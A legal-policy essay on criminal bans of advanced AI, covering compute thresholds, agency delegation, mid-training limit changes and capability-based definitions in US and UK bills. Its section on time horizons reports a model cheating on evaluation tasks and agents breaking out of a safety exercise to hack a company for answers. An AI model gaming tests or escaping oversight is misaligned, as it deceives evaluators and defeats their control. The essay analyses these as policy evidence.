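It would be better to make the original developer responsible for the records. The developer could sign a statement of the total compute to accompany every copy of the weights, and anyone who trained the model further would add their own operations to the total. The excuse already suggested for people who reasonably rely on a published total would also cover reliance on this statement, and falsifying the statement would be an offense. To make false statements easier to catch, the law could also require the developer to keep its logs and some intermediate versions of the model,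 so that an inspector could rerun a short stretch of the training and compare the results.

The AI Diffusion Rule included only a small part of this. According to its explanatory text, exporters using the exemption for listed places had to tell the recipient the item's classification number, including for items under 4E091, which covers model weights. But the regulation itself, in the copy kept by AGORA, applies that requirement only to chips and their related software and technology. Even if the requirement had applied to weights, the recipient would have learned from the number that the model was controlled, not how much compute it had taken to train, and the number would not have helped someone planning to fine-tune a model below the compute threshold.

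Suppose a developer sells a model to a Canadian company and claims that training it took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, when it took 1.1 × 10²⁶. The Canadian company believes the claim and sends a copy of the model to Brazil. The company has not willfully broken the law, so it should not face prison, although it might still face a civil penalty. The developer may be guilty of causing the violation. If the Canadian company had given the false figure to the Commerce Department, it would have to correct the figure promptly after learning something that would alert a reasonably prudent person to the error.

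### Two models of equal ability

Suppose two unpublished models, Ash and Birch, each have 400 billion active parameters. Ash's developer trained it on 46 trillion tokens, which took 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. Birch's developer had better data, so it needed only 25 trillion tokens, or 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The models get the same scores on every test and are equally useful to someone planning a cyberattack.

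Under 4E091, willfully sending Ash to a Brazilian company without a license could have led to 20 years in prison. 4E091 required no license for sending Birch. Proof that Ash was no more dangerous than Birch would not have changed the verdict.

The Bureau of Industry and Security based its proxy on a general agreement that more compute improves performance "given a fixed model architecture". The proxy may be good enough for choosing which exports officials should review, but it cannot justify treating Ash's exporter as a criminal and Birch's as an ordinary business when the difference between them is that Ash's developer was less efficient.

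A model's status under the rule also doesn't track changes in its ability. If Birch's developer trained it for another 4 × 10²⁵ operations to improve its Portuguese, Birch would become controlled too. This extra training would take about 58 days on the 20,000 chips from the earlier example.

Suppose the developer publishes Birch as it was before the extra training. Anyone in the world can then download a model as good as Ash, so stopping the export of Ash protects nothing. But Ash remains controlled because it used at least as many operations as it takes to match Birch, whether with Birch's methods (6 × 10²⁵) or Ash's own (1.1 × 10²⁶).

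The result is even odder if Ash is slightly worse than Birch. The agency explained that the rule excluded models less powerful than the best published one, and Ash would now fit that description. But the exclusion as worded compared the number of operations "needed", so Ash is still controlled if that number is based on Birch's methods, though not if it is based on Ash's own. A drafter could fix this by excluding any model no more capable than the best published one, regardless of compute, but a court would then have to compare what the two models can do.

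## Letting an agency change the threshold that defines the crime

The threshold in 4E091 could rise without any official deciding to raise it. A legislature that wants someone to be accountable for each change can have an agency set the number instead. A fixed number soon goes out of date, and legislatures are slow to update it, partly because few of their members could judge whether to lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁵.

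Agencies routinely adjust limits on pollutants and food additives, but this power is harder to accept when exceeding the limit can mean prison. A prison sentence expresses public condemnation, and most people would want elected representatives to decide what deserves it. The government that sets the threshold also employs the prosecutors, so it could be tempted to change the threshold to target a company it dislikes. Changes also create a problem of notice, because a developer that read the statute carefully last year may be breaking the law this year. The argument for delegation is that the legislature can still choose the forbidden conduct, the mental element and the maximum sentence, and leave only a technical estimate to the agency.

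### What American courts allow

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not give that power away. The Supreme Court applies the doctrine loosely, allowing an agency to make binding rules if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it. In 1935 the Court struck down two parts of the National Industrial Recovery Act for lacking such a principle, and both parts carried criminal penalties. The Court has not struck down a grant of power to a federal agency on this ground since then.

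The leading case on regulatory crimes is *United States v. Grimaud* (1911). Pierre Grimaud and another man grazed sheep in California's Sierra Forest Reserve without the permit that the Secretary of Agriculture's rules required. Congress had authorized the Secretary to make rules protecting the reserves and had made breaking them a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, but it had not itself required a permit. The trial court dismissed the charges because the Secretary had, in effect, written the crime. The Supreme Court first split evenly, then heard the case again and unanimously reinstated the charges. It reasoned that Congress had created the offense and fixed the punishment, while the Secretary had only filled in details.

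*Touby v. United States* (1991) involved a much more serious crime. Daniel and Lyrissa Touby made a stimulant known as Euphoria, which the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had banned by a temporary order. They argued that Congress must give an agency more specific instructions when the agency's decision creates a crime. The Court unanimously upheld their convictions. It did not decide whether they were right about the stricter test, because the drug statute "meaningfully" limited the Attorney General's choices and would have passed that test. The Toubys also objected that the Attorney General was both defining crimes and choosing which to prosecute. The Court replied that the nondelegation doctrine separates Congress from the executive and does not govern how the executive divides its own work.

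The conviction in *Gundy v. United States* (2019) was upheld by a narrower margin. Herman Gundy had committed a sex offense before Congress passed a national registration law in 2006, and the law let the Attorney General specify how it applied to people like him. Failing to register carried up to ten years in prison. Four justices upheld the law by reading it to require the Attorney General to register earlier offenders as soon as feasible, with discretion only over the practical details. Justice Samuel Alito supplied the fifth vote but was willing to reconsider the Court's approach to delegation in a later case. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for three dissenters, objected that Congress had let the nation's chief prosecutor decide which of half a million people the criminal law would cover.

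*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The case began when fishing companies objected to a rule that made them pay for government-approved observers on their boats. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. If Congress bans training "advanced" models without saying who defines the word, an agency cannot expect a court to accept its number. If Congress expressly tells the agency to choose a number within stated limits, the court checks that the agency stayed within them and reasoned properly.

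In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court declined to tighten the nondelegation doctrine, though many lawyers had expected it to after *Gundy*. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, at a rate the Federal Communications Commission adjusts every quarter. The Court upheld the scheme 6–3 because the statute limits the fund to what is sufficient for purposes that Congress described. It also refused to require a numerical cap. This is encouraging for an adjustable compute limit, but the case did not involve criminal penalties, and *Touby* left open whether Congress must give an agency more specific guidance when the agency's rules define a crime. A prudent drafter would write a statute that could pass that stricter test.

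President Donald Trump's executive order of 9 May 2025, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, has a similar aim. It directs agencies to list the regulations that people can be prosecuted for breaking, with the required mental state and penalty for each, and to identify the criminal consequences of new ones. It discourages prosecuting people who did not know that their conduct was unlawful. The order binds officials rather than Congress, and it exempts laws related to national security, which might well include a ban on dangerous AI.

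### How temporary drug scheduling works

The law in *Touby* is the closest existing model for an emergency compute limit. A DEA order can place a new drug in Schedule I, the most restricted class, and making a Schedule I drug can carry up to 20 years in prison. The procedure has six steps:

1. The DEA identifies a substance that is not already on a schedule and is not an approved medicine.
2. It examines the pattern of abuse, how widespread and serious the abuse is, and the risk to public health.
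3. It finds that a ban is necessary "to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety".
4. It publishes a notice, informs the health department and considers that department's comments. The ban cannot begin for at least 30 days.
5. The order lasts two years, with one more year available if the DEA has begun the process for a permanent ban. When the Toubys were convicted, the limits were one year and six months.
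6. A permanent ban requires a scientific and medical evaluation by the health department and a fuller rulemaking. Without one, the temporary ban lapses.

No one can ask a court to review the temporary order directly, but a defendant can challenge it at trial. Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, wrote separately in *Touby* to stress the importance of being able to challenge the order at trial.

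For an AI version, Congress would have to define the crime and set a range for the limit, perhaps from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. It would also have to name the danger that justifies lowering the limit, such as models trained below the current limit soon being able to help someone kill thousands of people. A separate scientific body could fill the health department's role. Developers should be able to challenge a new limit in court before it takes effect, rather than having to commit a twenty-year felony to find out whether the agency followed the rules.

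An AI agency would find it harder to gather the kind of evidence the DEA uses. The DEA can count overdoses and seizures, but an AI agency would be trying to act before anyone has built the dangerous model. It might have tests showing that a new model performs as well as an older one trained with three times the compute, and a forecast of what the next model will do. That is weaker evidence than a hospital record, and Congress would have to decide openly whether it is enough.

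The 30-day notice could give developers time to finish a training run that the new limit would prohibit. A developer with 100,000 chips of the kind in the earlier example could start training when the agency published its proposal and reach 10²⁶ operations before the new limit took effect. Drug makers can also rush production during a notice period, but an AI developer could finish the most dangerous model yet made and then copy it without limit. An AI statute could freeze new runs above the proposed limit during the notice period, with a much lighter penalty for breaking the freeze.

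### Four designs for updating

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10²⁵ threshold through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation (*Article 51*). The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, can block a delegated act within three months, and can extend that period by another three. The planned model takes under ten weeks to train, so its developer could start and finish training within the initial three months. That delay matters less under the AI Act, where crossing the threshold brings safety duties, than it would under a criminal ban. EU treaties also allow the Commission to amend only the "non-essential" parts of a law, and a threshold that decided who went to prison might not count as non-essential.

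The Commission does not seem to have used this power in 2026. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The EU amended the AI Act in July, but the duties for the largest general-purpose models stayed on their original timetable, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) says the amendments addressed problems such as missing technical standards and the setting up of national authorities. An agency that can update a threshold quickly may therefore not do so, even when the number is plainly old.

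The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill from American senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would keep the final decision in Congress. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to join a government testing program. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, which need not use compute, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. The resolution would have to pass both chambers and go to the president, with no fast track. The penalty would be a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no prison term.

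This design almost removes the delegation problem, because Congress makes every change, but changes also lose most of their speed. Congress cannot copy the EU's compromise, in which one chamber can block a change, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that a single chamber cannot veto an executive decision. Congress can require that each new number be approved by law, or let new numbers take effect unless it passes a law to block them.

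ControlAI's UK draft has ministers update descriptions instead of numbers. It lets the Home Secretary extend a list of precursor skills, such as independent cyberattack, and a list of "accelerants", which are research goals that would make superintelligence much easier to build. Additions could have severe consequences, because intentionally pursuing a listed accelerant, or intentionally doing work designed to materially improve a listed skill, carries up to life in prison.

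New skills need a vote of approval in both Houses of Parliament. The drafters apparently meant to require the same for new accelerants, but the subsection that should do so refers to itself by mistake. Read literally, the draft leaves new accelerants to its default procedure, under which regulations stand unless either House rejects them, which almost never happens. A court might correct such an obvious slip, but Parliament should fix it first. The draft also requires the Home Secretary to show Parliament the threats and evidence behind safety precautions, which are backed by a fine, before prescribing them. It imposes no such duty before adding an accelerant, even though the stakes are higher.

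British courts have no nondelegation doctrine for striking down an Act of Parliament, so the Act itself has to contain these safeguards. British drug law is a better model. The Home Secretary can ban a new drug immediately for up to a year, but the order lapses after 40 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses approve it. Such an order does not make simple possession of the drug a crime.

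The MIRI draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, allows the fastest change. The head of the treaty's technical body could change compute limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would last 30 days and then need approval from the Executive Council, where the United States and China would each have a veto. If either vetoed it, the old limit would return. The same official could also change which research is forbidden in this way, which is a far bigger power than changing a compute limit.

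A domestic prosecutor could not safely rely on a limit set only by the treaty body. Scher and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol, which restricts ozone-depleting chemicals, as a treaty that Congress implemented through domestic law. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that later decisions by the Protocol's members were not law that American courts could enforce, and warned that treating them as law would raise serious constitutional problems. An American agency would therefore have to use powers granted by Congress to adopt each new limit, which would take up some of the 30 days.

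### A limit that falls halfway through training

Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP when the developer begins training the planned model. Training will take 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, so the run is legal. After about 35 days, when the developer has used 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a new limit of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes effect.

The model will reach the limit in another 8 days and 16 hours. The developer had planned 26 days of training beyond that point. At the 2024 rental prices quoted earlier, the developer has already spent about $17 million on chips.

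The US Constitution forbids ex post facto laws, which punish acts that were legal when people did them, and Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights has a similar rule. A prosecutor therefore could not charge the developer for the 35 days of training before the change, or for starting a run that it planned to take to 4.8 × 10²⁵. Even if the new limit were 2 × 10²⁵ and the model were already over it when the change took effect, the developer would not have committed a crime by reaching that point.

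The rule does not protect the rest of the run, because if the developer trains past 3 × 10²⁵ after the change, it can be punished for that. American courts would probably reject the objection that most of the total compute was lawful when used. In *Gryger v. Burke* (1948), the Supreme Court upheld a longer sentence for a repeat offender even though one of his earlier crimes predated the repeat-offender law, because the extra punishment was for the latest crime. The earlier compute would likewise be background to a new act. The judge would still have to tell the jury to convict only for training after the new limit took effect.

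Possession raises a similar problem. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), a Georgia man had legally bought liquor for his own use before the state made possessing it a crime. The Supreme Court held that Georgia could punish him for keeping it afterward. If the AI statute covered holding a model above the limit as well as training one, a company that finished the planned model years ago could become guilty of a crime by keeping the file on its server. The statute should give such companies time to delete the model, surrender it or apply for a permit.

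If the agency raised the limit again, a developer that had exceeded the lower one might still be guilty. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), the Court allowed a prosecution for selling arms during an embargo that the president had since lifted. Under the MIRI procedure, a developer could therefore be charged with breaking a 30-day limit that one of the two governments refused to keep. European human rights law is usually more generous to defendants when a later criminal law is milder, but it is less clear how that applies to a limit always meant to be temporary.

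Since the Constitution would allow the government to stop the run, the legislature has to decide when it should. Letting existing projects finish is the simplest fair rule, but it would encourage developers to start enormous runs whenever they expected a lower limit. The EU has a similar exemption for high-risk AI systems such as hiring software. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, explains that systems already on the market when the rules begin are generally exempt until someone significantly modifies them. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, called this a loophole that encourages companies to release risky products early.

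The MIRI draft, by contrast, may allow very little further training of models that are half-trained when the treaty begins. If such a model counts as an existing one, its developer would reach the 10²³ FLOP limit on further training in about three and a half hours.

Erben and colleagues recommend against changing the EU's threshold in the middle of a model's development except in extraordinary circumstances, because training usually takes two to six months. They suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year and publishing forecasts of how it is likely to change. Overall, they prefer continuous assessment by a standing expert body, but a criminal law has more reason to keep to fixed dates.

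A reasonable rule would let the planned model continue to 4.8 × 10²⁵ if the developer had registered that total before the agency proposed the new limit. The developer could not increase the total later, and the agency could still order the run to stop if it had evidence of danger. A developer that ignored such an order would have little basis for claiming it lacked notice. If the agency gave a few weeks' warning but no exemption, the developer could redesign the run to end at 12.5 trillion tokens, which would waste less than an abrupt stop.

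### Updating a list of capabilities

An agency could update a list of forbidden capabilities instead of a compute threshold. The list would need fewer changes, because a model that can design a biological weapon is dangerous whether training it took 10²⁶ operations or 10²⁴.

But adding an ability to the forbidden list is a larger choice than lowering a compute limit. When an agency lowers a limit from 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁵, it is mostly estimating how much compute now produces a danger that Congress has already identified. An agency that adds persuasion or moneymaking to the list is deciding what society should fear and how much useful work to forbid as a result. It is hard to count that decision among the details that *Grimaud* allows officials to fill in.

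Adding a capability to the prohibited list also creates more trouble for holders of existing models than changing a compute limit does. The original developer can check a new compute limit against its records in an afternoon. After the list changes, every holder of a capable model has to find out whether the model has the newly forbidden ability, perhaps one nobody had thought to test for. If possession is a crime, a holder could be breaking the law before it has had time to run the tests.

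For a crime with a long sentence, the agency should therefore have more freedom to change the compute threshold than the list of prohibited capabilities. It could temporarily lower the threshold within a range fixed by statute, but adding a capability to the list would require a vote of the legislature. That vote might come too late or never. In the meantime, the agency could require developers to test for the new capability and report the results, and could fine those who refuse. The results would give the legislature better evidence for its vote.

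## Crimes defined by what the model can do

Before a legislature can forbid a list of capabilities, it has to define each one. Suppose the worry is AI that attacks hospitals. A law could punish the developer of a model that has shut down a hospital's computers, so that the crime depends on harm done. It could forbid any model that is able to shut them down, even if nobody has ever used it that way. It could forbid models capable of any kind of unaided hacking, treating that skill as a precursor capability on the theory that a model that has it is probably close to something worse. Or it could forbid models made for attacking hospitals, so that the crime depends on purpose and a general model that happens to be good at such attacks would be legal.

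Drafters often combine harm, precursor skills, large-scale capabilities and purpose in one definition, although each calls for different evidence. Victims and damage are evidence of harm. Testers can look for a precursor skill directly, but a prosecutor usually has to infer from smaller tests that a model could do something on an enormous scale. Emails, training data and advertisements can show purpose.

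Criminal law already deals with harm after it happens. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that prosecutors issued criminal subpoenas to OpenAI after a mass shooting at Florida State University. They are investigating whether the company could be liable for information the attacker got from its chatbot. Such a prosecution might make companies more careful, but it begins only after someone has died. The sponsors of both superintelligence bills want to act earlier, so they based their definitions mainly on power and precursors.

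### How the American definition changed

Sanders and Casar had not yet released the full text of their bill when they announced it on 3 September (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). They defined superintelligence in their summary, then defined it differently in a 23 September press release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted.

| | Summary, 3 September | Press release, 23 September |
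|---|---|---|
| Compared with people | Matches or exceeds them | Exceeds them |
| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Systems that someone could easily modify to qualify | Included | Not mentioned |
| Power over humanity | Can plan and carry out its disempowerment | Can destroy or disempower it |
| Power over the government | Overthrowing or undermining it | Overthrowing it |

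Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the bill's definition in nearly the same terms as the press release, with "most domains or tasks" as the measure of breadth. Neither source mentions easy modification, but that doesn't prove the sponsors dropped it, since news reports and press releases leave things out.

Removing "match" makes the ban narrower. Many researchers distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would roughly equal human reasoning across the board. The September summary would have banned both. Under the later wording, a company could build a system that did every office job about as well as a competent person, as long as it was no better. (It would still have to wait for the separate pause on large training runs to end.)

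Neither version states which people the model has to beat. Suppose testers compare a model with people in 100 fields. It beats the average adult in 80 of them, the typical professional in 45 and the best expert in 10. The model is a superintelligence, and therefore illegal, only if "human" means the average adult. The count also depends on how the testers divide up the fields. A model that is excellent at mathematics gains one field if they treat mathematics as a single field, and five if they list algebra, geometry and three other branches separately.

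The bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, which would set up government testing of large models, has a stricter definition. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarizes it as covering systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human thinking across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape control. Apparently a system needs all of these features, so a highly capable model that only answered questions would not count. But a wrong classification under that bill would mostly affect what a testing program studies, while under Sanders and Casar's bill it could determine whether someone spends 20 years in prison.

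If the phrase about easy modification were dropped, a developer could sell a model just below the capability threshold that a customer could push over it with an afternoon of fine-tuning. Keeping the phrase would require courts to decide how much money, skill and time a modification could take and still be done "easily", much as they have had to interpret "readily converted" in American gun law.

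The sponsors also listed lesser abilities. According to Roll Call, Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include deceiving humans, modifying their own functions, and giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. (Uplift is the help a model gives a person beyond what they could get from books and search engines.) Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that Casar also told reporters the bill targets AI that builds better versions of itself without human input. Stan, however, describes self-modification as a warning sign for officials to watch for, which is much milder than a ban.

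If these characteristics do amount to a ban, the wording needs to be more precise. Ordinary chatbots can deceive people, at least in the sense of writing a convincing lie when a user asks for one, and a coding assistant can edit the program that runs it. Uplift is easier to test, because an experimenter can give the model to one group, withhold it from another and compare their work. But the result depends on who takes part. A model may help a biology student a lot and an experienced virologist hardly at all, so the law would have to specify what kind of person the model must help.

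### The British definition

ControlAI's May draft of the UK bill defines superintelligence entirely by its power. Clause 3 covers an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The bill that Sobel introduced in September, as quoted by Mondaq (2026), changes only one word of this definition, from "capabilities" to "capability". The change probably would not help a defendant argue that the definition excludes a system whose power comes from several modest skills combined, because British statutes treat the singular as including the plural unless the context shows otherwise. ControlAI may have made larger changes elsewhere in the bill.

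Clause 3 doesn't specify whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one, or whether it must do so without human help. A program that hides a foreign spy ring's messages from the intelligence services would circumvent one of the listed authorities and could seriously damage national security, but few people would call it a superintelligence. A court would probably look for a way to exclude such a program. Adding "without meaningful human direction" to the clause would exclude it explicitly.

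More strangely, this definition makes a model's legal status depend on the strength of the country's defenses. If the army moved its communications to a badly protected network, a model that had sat unchanged on a company's server for a year could suddenly count as superintelligent. The company would have no way of knowing, since the army does not publish its weaknesses. Better police software could also make an illegal model legal.

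Nobody can safely test whether a model could overcome the British state, so the draft relies heavily on four precursor skills, which clause 5 requires the Home Secretary to specify:

- gaining unauthorized access to computer systems;
- manipulating people into actions that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm, or that are contrary to public safety, public health or national security;
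- getting hold of enough money, credit or income to acquire services, staff or other resources;
- designing, making or procuring dangerous technology, such as chemical weapons or armed robots.

The system must be able to do these things independently. It still counts as independent if a person supplies resources or carries out its instructions, but not if a person meaningfully directs the important steps. A developer could not avoid the definition by having an employee approve each step, because the test is whether the system could do the work without that employee.

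Clause 5 sets no minimum level for any of the skills. On a literal reading, a trading program that earns £20 a month has the financial skill, because £20 will rent a small web server. The drafters could define the skills this loosely because clause 7 punishes intentional work designed to produce a "material improvement" in a skill, not merely having one.

The sentence of up to life in prison therefore depends on the word "material". Under clause 13, an improvement is material if an expert, using the evidence reasonably available, would think it a "meaningful increase" in the system's capacity. "Meaningful" is not much clearer than "material", although the definition does tell the court to ask an expert. The definition also applies only "for the purposes of this section", and clause 13 deals with safety precautions, where the penalty is a fine. The draft does not define "material" for clause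 7, which carries the sentence of up to life.

Suppose a security company trains a model to find weaknesses in its customers' networks, and the model's success rate on practice targets rises from 30 to 45 percent. The customers have given permission, but the same skill would work on networks whose owners have not. The company meant to improve the model, and most experts would call the increase meaningful. Clause 7 expressly rules out the defense that the activities were meant to produce benefits. A sensible prosecutor would probably not charge the company, but its engineers should not have to depend on that. A legislature could protect them by licensing defensive work.

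### Crimes based on a tool's purpose

The security company would be safer under a definition based on purpose, and British law on child sexual abuse provides a template. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in 2025, made it an offense to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI image generator made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. RPC calls it the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which suggests that it has become law.

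This offense covers a general image generator that someone has fine-tuned on abuse images, but not the original generator, even if a determined user could get it to produce an illegal picture. Prosecutors can usually prove what the fine-tuned version was for from the training files and the seller's messages to customers, so they do not have to measure how well it works. Someone who builds a tool for this purpose would have little basis for claiming they lacked notice that it was illegal.

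On 18 March 2026, the House of Lords approved broader amendments to the same bill, which would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. For adult users, RPC says this means content that promotes terrorism, violence or threats to national security or public safety. For children, it also includes pornography and encouragement of suicide, self-injury or eating disorders. Companies would have to assess and address the risks before releasing a chatbot in Britain, and offenders could face up to five years in prison.

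These amendments define the crime by what the chatbot produces, regardless of what its developer intended. This is hard on developers of general chatbots, which occasionally produce almost anything. If a chatbot gives 50 million replies a day and one in ten million contains forbidden content, it will produce five forbidden replies a day. A workable offense would therefore have to punish the failure to take reasonable precautions or set a maximum rate of forbidden replies.

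It is unclear whether the chatbot amendments survived. In June, RPC expected the government to oppose them in the House of Commons, because ministers preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, which regulates internet services. But RPC also called the bill an Act, which it would become only after both Houses had agreed on its text.

A definition based on the purpose of training would be of limited use against superintelligence. It would cover someone who fine-tunes a model to attack power stations, but not a developer that trains a very large general model to be a better assistant and finds that it has also become good at attacking power stations. Dangerous models are probably more likely to appear in the second way, since developers train for broad ability.

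### Bright lines or ordinary words

A year before the two bills appeared, Katalina Hernández, a lawyer who works on AI safety, argued against broad definitions in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025). She objected to proposals to ban any AI that "could lead to human extinction". A ban has to operate before the harm, she argued, but a definition that refers only to the final catastrophe cannot apply until it has happened, when no courts will be left to enforce it. She concluded that the law should forbid the features that would make a catastrophe possible, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale, or deceive people systematically.

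This argument defeats only definitions based on harm. A system that could cause extinction has that power before it uses it, and a law can forbid the power, as both bills try to do. Her practical point is stronger. A model's ability to disempower humanity can't be conclusively proven until it does so, and before then a prosecutor would have to rely on forecasts that a jury might reasonably doubt. A court can examine much sooner whether a model is able to copy itself to another computer.

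Hernández wants each precursor to have a precise threshold, and uses nuclear controls as her example. She cites a ban on tests of any explosive yield, "significant quantities" of 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and a limit for missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. International inspectors use the significant quantities to plan their checks, and several countries lawfully hold tonnes of plutonium. The missile figures come from an informal arrangement that restrains exports rather than possession. The significant quantities and missile figures therefore give more support to using numbers to decide what officials should inspect or license than to using them to decide who is a criminal.

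Unlike plutonium, systematic deception also has no physical quantity that an inspector can measure. Compute is the closest equivalent to plutonium's weight among the quantities involved in building an AI model, but Hernández considers it a blunt proxy that policymakers will fall back on if nobody offers them anything better.

She was partly answering a question from TsviBT, a pseudonymous writer on AI risk, who had asked whether fuzzy definitions of AGI are a problem when the legal system uses fuzzy definitions all the time. A murder verdict, for example, can depend on whether the killer intended to kill and whether they reasonably believed their own life was in danger. Courts decide these questions even though nobody can measure an intention or a reasonable belief.

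Hernández replied that society can absorb mistakes in murder trials, whereas a mistake about AGI could end civilization. She added that the threat of prison discourages people from conduct that might count as murder. She expected an AGI ban to follow the EU's AI Act, which relies mainly on fines, and companies to treat those fines as a cost of business. They would comply with the ban's wording while defeating its purpose, as multinationals do when they arrange their affairs to stop just short of tax evasion. She thought a ban that companies could avoid 80 percent of the time would be useless.

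The bills of 2026 weaken the second half of that reply, since individuals could face 20 years or life in prison under them. The tax example also works against her. Tax law is full of detailed rules, so companies can get as close as possible to breaking it without doing so. A precise capability threshold would similarly encourage developers to train to just below it and stop. Many countries have added general anti-avoidance rules to their tax laws for this reason, using deliberately open-ended words such as "abusive".

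But vague words also deter people who are doing nothing wrong. A cautious university might abandon useful research on persuasion because its lawyers could not rule out a prosecution for improving "human manipulation capability". A law could get the benefit of both kinds of rule by letting officials use broad words when ordering a project to stop, but requiring a precise threshold before anyone goes to prison. The developer could obey the order and contest it afterwards, though this would delay the project somewhat.

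### A limit of 40 hours

The closest thing to a single number for capability is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes for leading systems. METR gives a model a set of computer tasks and finds out how long each takes a skilled person. Models usually do well on short tasks and worse on long ones. METR then fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, so a model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

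Whether a developer has committed a crime defined by capabilities can depend on how an evaluator scores cheating. Suppose a statute makes it a crime to produce a model with a time horizon of 40 hours or more, about a working week, which looks like the kind of bright line Hernández wants. In June 2026, METR published results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had cheated on some of the tasks. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours under a third scoring method. The developer would be well within the law on the lowest figure but would have committed the crime on either of the others.

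Testers can report different success rates for the same attempts, depending on how they count cheating. For example, a model might make ten attempts at tasks that take people 40 hours, completing four without cheating, failing three, and fooling the scoring program in the other three. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40 percent and the model falls short of the threshold. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 percent. If the tester excludes the attempts that involved cheating, the rate is four out of seven, or 57 percent.

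The right rule on cheating depends on what the legislature fears. Cheating should count as failure if the fear is of AI that can do long and difficult projects, because the model did not do the project. But if the legislature fears AI that escapes human control, cheating may be the most alarming result. Axios reported that more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of a safety exercise in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. A strict examiner would have failed them on the assignment, but they plainly had the "cybersecurity attack capability" in the British draft.

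The tester also has to notice the cheating. Research from the UK's AI Security Institute suggests that cheating could become harder to detect as models improve, Mondaq reports. A tester who misses it will score it as honest success, so a developer could be convicted only because the test was careless.

A legislature should write the scoring rule into the statute. Even then, a 40-hour limit would be hard to measure, because METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A 12-hour limit would be easier to measure, but it is not obvious that people should be imprisoned for training a model that can do 12 hours of competent programming.

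### Bringing out an ability

Even an honest model's score depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out what it can do. Suppose the developer of the planned model asks it to break into a practice network, and it refuses because its training discourages hacking. A tester rewords the request as a game, and the model tries but fails. The tester then gives it a web browser, a place to keep notes and the ability to run programs, and it succeeds once in 50 attempts. After a week of fine-tuning on solved examples, it succeeds half the time. A law against models that "can" break into networks does not specify which of these results a court should use.

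The number of attempts alone can make an enormous difference. If the model succeeds with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, and a 98 percent chance in 200. For some crimes one success is enough, so a burglar who can try every door in a city does not need to be good at picking locks. Reliability matters more in making a nerve agent, because a wrong step may kill the chemist and end the project.

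A successful test can prove that a model has an ability, but a failed test shows only that the testers did not find it with the methods they used. This helps the prosecution at trial, because it needs only one convincing demonstration. Even a month of failed tests gives the developer little assurance, because someone else may find the ability a year later with a better prompt.

A fair statute would therefore specify the tools, number of attempts and computing budget allowed in the test, and whether testers may switch off safeguards or train the model further. These conditions should roughly match what a real attacker could do. For example, someone who has stolen a model's weights can fine-tune it in secret, while someone who has only paid access to a chatbot cannot.

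The developer usually knows best how to get good results from its own model, but it has an obvious reason not to find prohibited capabilities. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Department of Energy offer standardized and classified testing. According to the text on congress.wiki, the tests would have to match or exceed the jailbreaking techniques (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) expected in the real world. ControlAI's draft would let a government inspector demand access to any AI system during an inspection and test it, if necessary without the developer watching. The inspector could also forbid the developer to keep or copy the test's design or detailed results.

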